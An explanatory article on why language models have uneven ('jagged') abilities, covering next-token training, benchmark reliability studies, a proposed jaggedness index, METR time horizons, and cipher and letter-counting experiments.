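# Uneven capabilities in language models: why one system can review code well and make images badly

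## What does it mean for a language model's abilities to be uneven?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the assistants that programmers use to write and check code. These models have uneven abilities, meaning that the same model can match an expert on one task and fail at another that most people would call no harder. Researchers often call such a model "jagged".

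Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good case to start from. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts it first among 74 models, with 65 points on the firm's intelligence index against a median of 40. Much of its reputation rests on code. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company credits the model with helping its engineers through software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. The launch testimonials, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, summarises, praise it for finding issues that other models do not. (A seller picks its own testimonials, of course, but the outside ranking points the same way.)

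Suppose a programmer watches a language model track down a subtle bug, then asks it for a photorealistic picture of a harbour at dusk. At best, the model writes code that draws the harbour in simple shapes. An ordinary image generator would make a far better picture, but nobody would trust it to find the bug.

### From predicting words to answering questions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so the network does not normally receive a word letter by letter.

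Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a network to predict the next token in a vast body of text, including web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else the developers can get. The network receives a passage that breaks off and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a sentence about a professor giving a student a lower grade, which stops after "than he". "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" hardly any. A separate program then compares the network's prediction with the word that came next. It computes how much each of the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) contributed to the error, and adjusts them to make the correct word slightly more probable. GPT-3, a model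 from 2020, had about 175 billion weights. The prediction error is called the training objective, and training aims to reduce it.

A finished model writes its replies the same way. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and the software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The draw is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

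Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant, because a pretrained model continues text, and in many documents the most natural continuation of a question is another question. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on example conversations and on the preferences of people they pay to pick the best of several replies. For code and mathematics, they can also score the model's own attempts automatically, for example with a test suite, and train on the results.

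Researchers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are collections of test items meant to measure one ability each. GSM8K consists of more than eight thousand word problems from elementary school mathematics, and FrontierMath of several hundred problems that range from undergraduate to research level. The usual score is the share of items that the model gets right. A model's scores on many such tests, put on a common scale and not averaged, make up its capability profile. People who call a model's abilities uneven are describing this profile, though they usually base the claim on anecdotes about a chatbot rather than on a set of scores.

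### The model and the system around it

Anecdotes about chatbots can mislead because people use a whole system, not just a model. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including the interface, tools and any other models it calls. Two people who say they tried ChatGPT may have used quite different networks.

The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though many people assume that the AI they can talk to aloud must be the smartest one available. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, it gave April 2024. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this sort of mix-up explains much of the public disagreement over AI. He argues that one camp has tried the free version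 or the voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes, while the other uses the newest models inside capable coding tools. If he is right, part of the unevenness people see in one model is a difference between an old model and a new one.

The system around a model can also cover the model's gaps. Anthropic's *Claude Design* describes a product in which the user asks for a visual, Claude builds a first version, and connectors pass the work to design programs such as Canva and Adobe's. The user may get a finished set of campaign graphics, but the language model itself produced only text, some of it code and some of it instructions to other software. To the user, a system that sends the request to a separate image generator can look exactly like one whose main network makes the image itself.

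The answer to "can Claude make pictures?" therefore depends on whether the asker means the network or the product. Researchers who measure unevenness also have to choose between the two. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compare the model alone with people who work without aids. They call this a simplification, since in practice both have calculators and search engines.

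### What a failure can mean

Even with the network pinned down, a bad result can come about in at least three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A language model may fail at a task because it can't produce the required kind of output. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as the input of all its current models and text as their output. If one of these models can't produce a photograph of a harbour, that is no evidence of how well it understands light or composition. More training on the same kind of text will not enable it to produce images. The developers would have to build an image output into the network or connect it to a model that has one.

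Claude can still produce some pictures by writing them as text. According to Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude does not generate photos or illustrations but does build diagrams, charts and interactive visuals out of HTML and SVG. SVG is a format that describes a picture in text, as a list of shapes with their positions and colours. The quality of these pictures does depend on Claude's skill, and a bar chart is much easier to describe as a list of shapes than a face is.

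A model may also have a good channel but little skill at the task. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2024), Karpathy complained that the best models of that summer could identify thousands of species of dogs and flowers in images but could not tell whether two circles overlap. The images were plainly reaching the models. In another of his examples, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, counted two "r"s in "barrier", which has three. This is a borderline case, because the model received the word as tokens rather than letters, so one could argue that the relevant information reached it only indirectly.

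A model can also have a skill but use it unreliably. Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems from a widely used mathematics benchmark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis in total, because the small ones still count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals, although the arithmetic was the same.

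Whether this failure shows an unreliable skill or a missing one depends on how we define the skill. If the skill is adding and doubling, the models had it, but an irrelevant clause caused errors. If it is working out which facts in a story matter, the models may never have had much of it and may have solved the original problems without needing it. Mitchell leans towards the more sceptical reading. Performance on one wording can't show which reading is right, which is why she objects to benchmarks that report only accuracy.

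Two models can have the same accuracy score but very different patterns of success. Suppose both get 50% on a test of a hundred problems, but one solves the same fifty every time and never solves the others, while the other solves each problem on about half of its attempts. Extra attempts don't help the first model. They help the second a great deal, provided that something can pick out the right answers: with five independent attempts per problem, at least one would be correct about 97% of the time. To tell which kind of model they have, testers need to run the same problems repeatedly, and preferably reword them too.

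### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The puzzle is decades older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving for something like a billion years, so people do them superbly and without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and he thought it feels hard mostly because humans are still bad at it.

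The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is not convinced by Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people are hard for machines and vice versa. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, notes that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how difficult each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. But the tasks that AI researchers discuss are a skewed sample. They leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and mostly leave out tasks that are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. With those tasks missing, the rest will fit Moravec's pattern, whatever the full set would have shown. Moravec's main example, computer vision, has also become less convincing. It was the standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when deep learning suddenly improved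 object recognition.

This seems right, and it means the paradox can't be used to forecast what machines will do next. But many tasks are still easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and that is enough to make abilities uneven. The paradox also doesn't explain the harbour example, since painting a convincing harbour is hard for most people and image generators do it quickly.

The word "jagged" comes from a study of office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. It came out as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). Each consultant first did a baseline task without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them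 to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting it.

Some of the consultants worked through 18 realistic product-development tasks. Compared with the control group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers of more than 40% higher quality. The researchers gave the rest a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The spreadsheet provided seemed to be enough to answer the question, but the accompanying interview notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with GPT-4. The paper reports an overall gap of 19 percentage points.

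The "jagged frontier" in the title is the imagined line between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about as difficult but are beyond it. The experiment is good evidence that such a line ran through these consultants' work and that they had trouble seeing it, because people who would probably have solved the problem alone accepted a plausible wrong answer. It is weak evidence about how much of their work was beyond the AI, because it included only one such task, which the researchers had chosen for that reason. They also measured how people performed with the model, not how the model performed alone. The model was GPT-4 in 2023, so the results don't show where the line runs for a model of late 2026.

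Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence" followed on 25 July 2024. O'Toole (2026) reconstructs the exchange in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Karpathy posted the term as a new coinage for models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail at very simple ones, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the term before. The term has stayed in use, and in November 2026 Mollick was calling Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability).

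Karpathy did not consider the failures fundamental. He thought models mainly lacked knowledge of what they do and don't know, and he expected better post-training to supply it. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, has been more pessimistic. Mitchell quotes his view that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this problem is very fundamental.

### Uneven compared with whom?

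People's abilities are uneven too, and a fine surgeon may be a hopeless cook. But for both Karpathy and Mitchell, models differ from people because human abilities come in bundles. Someone who can prove a theorem can also tell which of two decimals is bigger, so it is safe to infer the second ability from the first. People routinely make inferences like this about each other, and out of habit they make them about chatbots too.

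Morris and colleagues define jaggedness by comparing a model with a group of people, since any single person has odd gaps. They point out that even the group's average has peaks and valleys. A model whose peaks and valleys fall in the same places counts as smooth, even if it is better or worse than people across the board. It is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from theirs, and they propose an index to measure that difference.

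How uneven a model's abilities look depends on the group it is compared with. Morris and colleagues suggest either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Most adults can't find a subtle bug in a large program or paint a decent harbour, so compared with them, a model that finds the bug but makes the harbour look like a paper cutout is extraordinary at code and perhaps not so far off at drawing. Compared with professional programmers and illustrators, the same model is strong at code but draws too poorly to be hired as an illustrator.

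## How uneven are current models, and how is that measured?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 88% on a mathematics contest and 41% on a set of visual puzzles. These scores depend on how hard the questions are as well as on the model, so they don't show that it is twice as good at mathematics as at puzzles. The people who took the contest averaged about 42%, while people averaged 64% on the puzzles, so a score of 41% would be about average for the contest but is well below average for the puzzles.

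The human average isn't quite enough to judge a model's score either, because it doesn't show how much people's scores vary. If nearly everyone scored between 60% and 68% on the puzzles, a model with 41% would be worse than almost any person, but if people's scores ranged from 20% to 100%, many people would do no better than the model.

### A common scale

Morris and colleagues deal with both problems by measuring how far a model is from the human mean, in units of the human standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their mean). The result is a z-score:

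z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z-score of 0 means the model does as well as the average person, and a score of −1 means it does one standard deviation worse. The worked example uses two tests. The AIME 2025 has fifteen hard questions for American school students who did well in an earlier contest. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

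| Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro performs at about the level of the top 3% of contestants in mathematics and the bottom 16% of people in puzzle-solving.

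On some tasks the z-score would be extremely large. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, so the human standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it could give a computer a score in the thousands. If no human can do a task at all, the formula divides by zero. Morris and colleagues therefore clip scores to between −3 and 3. They concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile (the 99.9th corresponds to a z-score of 3.1). Clipping gives a model slightly better than the best people the same score as one that is vastly better.

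The clipped scores, one per task, make up what they call a jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, reduces the profile to a single number, the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped score on task i, and z̄ is the mean of the clipped scores. A perfectly smooth model, whose z-score is the same on every task, has a J of 0. J reaches its maximum of 3 when a model scores 3 on half of the tasks and −3 on the other half.

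With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a J of (1.99 − (−1.02)) / 2, or about 1.50, and Gemini 3 Pro has a J of (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model has a higher mean z-score (1.38, against 0.49) and is also more even, because its puzzle score is about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the older model's and its mathematics score is only 0.3 higher.

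### How the choice of tests changes the index

Morris and colleagues present these two tasks only as an illustration. They don't endorse the benchmarks, and they leave estimating J for real models to later research. Nobody should quote 1.50 as a fact about Gemini, because small changes to the inputs change the result.

J depends on which tests are included, even when the model stays the same. If the testers had used nine mathematics tests instead of one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.99 on all of them, then with the puzzles as the tenth test its J would drop to 0.90, as smooth as Gemini 3 Pro. If they had instead added a test of making photorealistic pictures to the original two, a model that can only output text would get the minimum score of −3, and J would rise to 2.05. Connecting the same model to an image generator would lower J again, which is one reason to say whether a profile describes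 a model or a system.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. The example compares Gemini's mathematics with that of contestants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, but compares its puzzle-solving with that of people in general. Suppose instead that the mathematics baseline came from ordinary adults who average one question out of fifteen, with a standard deviation of one. These figures are invented, but the AIME is hard enough to make a low average plausible. Both models' mathematics scores would then be far above 3 and would be clipped to 3, and J would be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

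The tests' maximum scores also affect the comparison between the two models. Full marks correspond to a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so even a perfect model has a J of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to full marks in mathematics and could gain at most half a standard deviation there, but it could gain 2.6 on the puzzles. The fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 may reflect a real change in the model, but two tests like these would have shown a fall for any successor that improved a lot.

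J is still a reasonable way to track successive models on a broad, fixed set of tasks with a single baseline, but it means very little without the accompanying list of tasks.

### Easy questions, asked many times

A z-score based on average accuracy also can't show whether a model gets the same question right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this, using 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

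The questions in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic the same. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models can't search the web or run code during the exam.

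On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. On the sixteen-out-of-sixteen measure they averaged 85.8%.

Some drop was inevitable, because a model has to get all sixteen answers right to complete a family. If every answer were equally and independently likely to be wrong, a model that is right 96% of the time would complete about 52% of families (0.96¹⁶), and one that is right 98% of the time would complete about 72%. The leading models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in some families.

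Errors are quite clumped in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, which according to Faisal scored 97.8% on a single try and completed 92.4% of the families. If its errors were independent, about 41 of the 136 families would contain at least one, but only about ten do. The 2.2% error rate equals 0.35 wrong answers per family across all 136, but because the errors all fall in about ten families, those families average between four and five wrong answers out of sixteen.

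So Astra was completely reliable on more than nine families in ten, and on the rest it failed a bit more than a quarter of the time. Even so, each of the top five models, including Astra, solved every family at least once in four attempts. The overall error rate of 2.2% is a poor guide to what a user will experience. Someone whose work involves one of the bad families will see errors often, while most other people will rarely see one.

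Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' general ranking but is not in the top five here. It completed 73.7% of the families, and the weakest of the 18 models completed 18.6%. Models can rank quite differently by what they can do at their best than by how dependably they do easy things.

These scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers deliberately selected questions that models had failed. They started with widely shared social media posts about silly mistakes, identified the abilities involved, and wrote new questions for each ability. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if failing it would look absurd in such a capable model. A random sample of easy questions would almost certainly have given higher scores. The selection also created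 a bias in the other direction. The five models were older ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the filter excluded any question that only newer models get wrong.

People made mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters got each original question right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores. Under Morris and colleagues' definition, a task on which the model beats the average person isn't obviously a valley in its profile. A fair comparison of reliability would require people to answer whole families of questions four times, and they might make mistakes out of boredom.

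Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. These errors include misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of the wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Part of the reason is that 316 of the exam's 544 questions (58%) include an image, but these still produced roughly twice as many errors per question as those with text alone. More reasoning before the answer also helped far less with images than with text, plausibly because reasoning can't recover a detail that the network failed to pick up from the picture.

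All of this concerns how well models interpret pictures. Kelly and colleagues left out image generation because they wanted text answers that they could mark objectively. Four is the only correct count of the mugs without steam, whereas two markers may well disagree about a painting of a harbour at dusk. That is a sensible reason, but it means that a benchmark designed to expose uneven abilities does not measure one of the most obvious examples.

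### Profiles by domain

A fuller profile needs a list of domains, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Morris and colleagues describe three options. A list of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, is short, because the leading theories of human cognition have only about ten to twenty main headings. But it may leave out things that models do and people don't, and a model that scores well on an ability may still do poorly at real work that needs it. A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is easier for users to interpret, but it can become too long. The European Commission's catalogue has about 14,000 skills. The third option is to base the list on what people use AI for, but that changes as AI changes the economy.

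*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) proposed the best-known cognitive profile. It takes ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned close to full marks for mathematics and next to nothing for storing new long-term memories, so its total describes hardly any of its individual abilities. The equal weights are a choice, and counting memory twice as much as mathematics would lower GPT-5's total. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these figures shouldn't stand in for the models of late 2026.

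METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses time as its common scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes on its own half of the time. METR first measured this on software and research tasks that take people between one second and sixteen hours. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

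In July 2025 METR extended the comparison to other domains. Software, contest mathematics and science questions had broadly similar horizons, but the horizon for operating a computer through its graphical interface was up to a hundred times shorter. Finding the right button on a screen requires a model to judge positions in an image, and mistakes in judging position are also the most common kind of error in Humanity's First Exam. The shorter horizon doesn't prove that poor vision is the cause, because using a computer takes other skills too.

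A hundredfold gap in time horizon between two domains is between six and seven doublings. If both domains double every four to seven months, the weaker one is between a little over two years and almost four years behind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends across domains, at different absolute levels. It also reports that METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, meaning the longest will be hundreds or thousands of times the shortest.

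The individual estimates are rough. METR (2026) estimated the software horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is eleven times the lower end, partly because there were few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. Estimates this uncertain can't reliably show that one model is 10% ahead of another, but the uncertainty is much too small to explain a hundredfold difference between domains.

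A model with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do a professional's day of work. METR compares it to a new hire or remote contractor who is competent but doesn't know the company, the code or the project's history. The test tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are some of the models' strongest areas.

### Gaps that are harder to score

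Benchmarks need questions with checkable answers, so they may miss other kinds of weakness. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) instead gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of large, open-ended projects before its public release. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, which he defined for this purpose as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer.

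In one project, Fable had to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable studied the source code of the keyboard's two control apps to learn how to change the colours of the keys and read input from the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked on the first try. In another project, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take up no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. It then searched the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had handed it in. But he stopped the experiment before the business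 launched, so it tested Fable's planning but not its ability to run a company.

The weaknesses were clearest in a third project, a website recreating a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI models, and found no major factual errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, although he had asked for something fun. When he complained, Fable produced a childish game that involved ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered without considering what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but hadn't identified any of them on its own.

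Mollick concludes that the remaining gaps are in taste and judgment, and that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. But in Humanity's First Exam, published two weeks later, the same model made at least one error in more than a quarter of the families of easy questions. The exam used questions chosen because they trip models up, most of them with images, and each model had to answer in one go without tools. In the Auden project, by contrast, Fable had other agents criticise every word and check the claims against the sources, so it may well have made simple errors and caught them. If so, Mollick's claim holds for the whole system on a long project, but not for the model answering an easy question alone.

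His evidence also differs in kind, since it is one experienced user's judgment of a handful of projects, with no scoring scheme and no humans doing the same work for comparison. Mollick isn't sure whether the dull website shows a weakness of the AI, a difference in taste, or his own failure to specify what he wanted. To get a z-score for taste, researchers would have to give the same brief to a group of human designers and have judges rate all the results without knowing who or what made them.

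## How does the training objective shape what a model does well?

The training objective partly explains why a language model is strong at some tasks and weak at others. For most of its training, the model is scored only on how well it predicts the next token, but people then use it for work where a few tokens matter a lot and most matter very little.

### What the loss counts

The pretraining objective is the average loss per token:

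L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and tₙ is the token at position n. p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) is the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. The Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all N positions. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive. With natural logarithms, the loss for a single token is 0 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats for a probability of 0.01.

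Slightly better predictions across many tokens can lower a model's training loss more than getting one crucial token right. Suppose a 100-token passage explains a bug, and one token names the variable that causes it. The model gives two variables a probability of 0.5 each, so its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. Making the model certain of the right variable would lower the total loss by 0.69 nats. Making each of the 100 tokens about 1% more probable than before would lower the loss by 0.01 nats per token, or 1 nat in total, but the model would then name the right variable only 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

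The training objective gives every token the same weight, so it rewards learning what is frequent in text, such as grammar, stock phrases and the usual layout of a code file, rather than what matters for the task. Predicting the right variable in a line of code also lowers the loss, and a big enough network with enough data can learn both. But the objective does not push the model to learn the variable first, even though that is what the programmer cares about.

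A gain of 0.01 nats per token is not trivial either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the average loss (log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If those figures are in nats per token, a gain of 0.01 took more than five months at the old pace and takes a little over three weeks at the new one.

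Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, split the loss on the answer to a multiple-choice question into three parts: one for replying with any of the options, one for choosing the right option, and one for wording it in the expected way. Accuracy depends only on the second part. They compared 49 trained models that differed mainly in their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. In all sixteen comparisons, most of the difference in loss came from the first part, which has no effect on accuracy.

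Loss on a benchmark's text was only weakly correlated with the benchmark score across 85 models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers. The correlation ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on GSM8K, a benchmark of elementary school mathematics. It would have been strongly negative if lower loss consistently went with higher scores. The models had 1 to 1.6 billion parameters, fairly similar losses and noisy scores, so this weak correlation doesn't mean that loss is uninformative when one model is vastly better than another.

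OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that tracking pretraining loss is key to understanding progress in AI, and that the other methods developers use mostly harness the intelligence that prediction training produces. That may well be right about the overall level of ability, but the loss is a single average, so it can't show which tasks an improvement helped. The loss doesn't fully determine overall ability either. According to Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, when pretraining loss stayed the same, the general capability score of reasoning models with public weights rose 52% as fast as the trend for the best of them (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Something other than pretraining loss, most likely post-training, must account for that part of the gain.

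### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Any effect of next-token training on finished models should be easiest to see on tasks where the right answer doesn't depend on how likely the text is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". To decode any message, the solver moves every letter back the same number of places.

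McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news service. They made a second set by replacing some words with improbable ones that still fit the grammar, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. They encoded all the sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a cipher people often use online to hide spoilers, and told the models the shift. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its errors tended towards more familiar text. For example, it decoded the name "Annathon" as "Annabeth".

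Bayes' rule explains why this happens. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the message is as a piece of writing. If a solver understands the cipher perfectly, the first factor is zero for every message except the right one, so the second makes no difference. A model understands the cipher imperfectly, so several candidates remain possible and the second factor favors the most ordinary one. McCoy and colleagues argue that any system trained to predict text well should behave somewhat as if it computed these two factors, though they don't claim that the network does so.

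The size of the shift made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. It got at least half right for shifts of one, three and thirteen, the three most common on the web, and under 3% for each of the other 22. Someone who can count back three letters can also count back two, so the difficulty of the procedure can't explain the gap. Sorting tasks show a similar pattern. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned far less often in web text. With numbers, it scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are about equally common.

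These dated figures come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that was given no special prompt to work step by step. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely answers are harder for such models, not that they are impossible.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. o1 was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but it still did better when the message was more likely.

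For o1, the gap between common and rare versions of a task had almost closed on easy items, but it reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the items harder. With likely messages, o1 did about equally well on the common shift cipher of 13 and the rare one of 12, but with less likely messages it did better on 13. When all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher than on the common one, even where accuracy was nearly the same.

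*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a later test in which a method for writing better instructions improved shift-cipher accuracy most on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, the earlier failure was partly one of elicitation (the prompts, tools and effort used to get a model to show what it can do), because the models could carry out the procedure once it was explained. The method also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini, which is now nearly two years old.

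McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run Python code to avoid this problem. A short program decodes all 25 cipher shifts equally well, however strange the message. Current coding assistants routinely run programs, so the probability of the answer should matter much less for these systems than for a model answering without running code. It probably matters most for tasks that no program can check, where a plausible but wrong answer is also harder for the user to notice.

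### Letters inside tokens

Ciphers also require a model to work with letters, which its input doesn't show directly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) notes that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". With a space in front, the same word becomes "stra" and "wberry". The splits also differ between companies. Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026).

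The list of numbers that represents the token "berry" doesn't initially encode the fact that it contains two "r"s. A model can learn this from text that spells words out or discusses spelling, but it has to learn the spelling of each token separately, and "apple" alone has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary because of differences such as capitals and spaces. The training objective gives little reward for learning spellings, since most sentences are just as easy to continue without them.

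This only partly explains why chatbots insisted that "strawberry" has two "r"s, although it is the usual explanation and the one given in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens, it got 99.9% right, so by 2023 the model had learned the letters of common tokens. It could still miscount them. In one of their examples, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters but also answered 30 when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29, so the model may have favoured the likelier answer, as in the cipher test.

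*CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of character-level tasks, found an average accuracy of 50.3% across a range of models. On counting tasks, accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and less on how the tokenizer split the word. If models failed only because tokenization hides letters from them, one would expect the split to matter more.

Rabe and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the network's input. They trained two versions of a small model on the same data in the same order, but in one they added information about each token's spelling to the list of numbers that represents the token. With this information, correct letter counts rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and correct answers about which letter is in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version spelled a word backwards correctly in 100 tries. Access to the spelling therefore helped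 with the first two tasks, but the model that had it still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong.

Larger models have improved a lot since the strawberry question became famous. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues wrote that many now answer it correctly but that small variants still tripped up recent models. The models seem to have learned a popular question more than they learned to count letters. The best models of late 2026 get nearly all of Humanity's First Exam right on a single try. Some of its questions involve letters, but the overall score doesn't isolate them. Models that reason before answering can also write a word out letter by letter, which usually gives each letter its own token, and then count the letters. Letter counting is therefore poor evidence of a current model's general ability, although it clearly showed how the input format can create a gap that no person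 would have.

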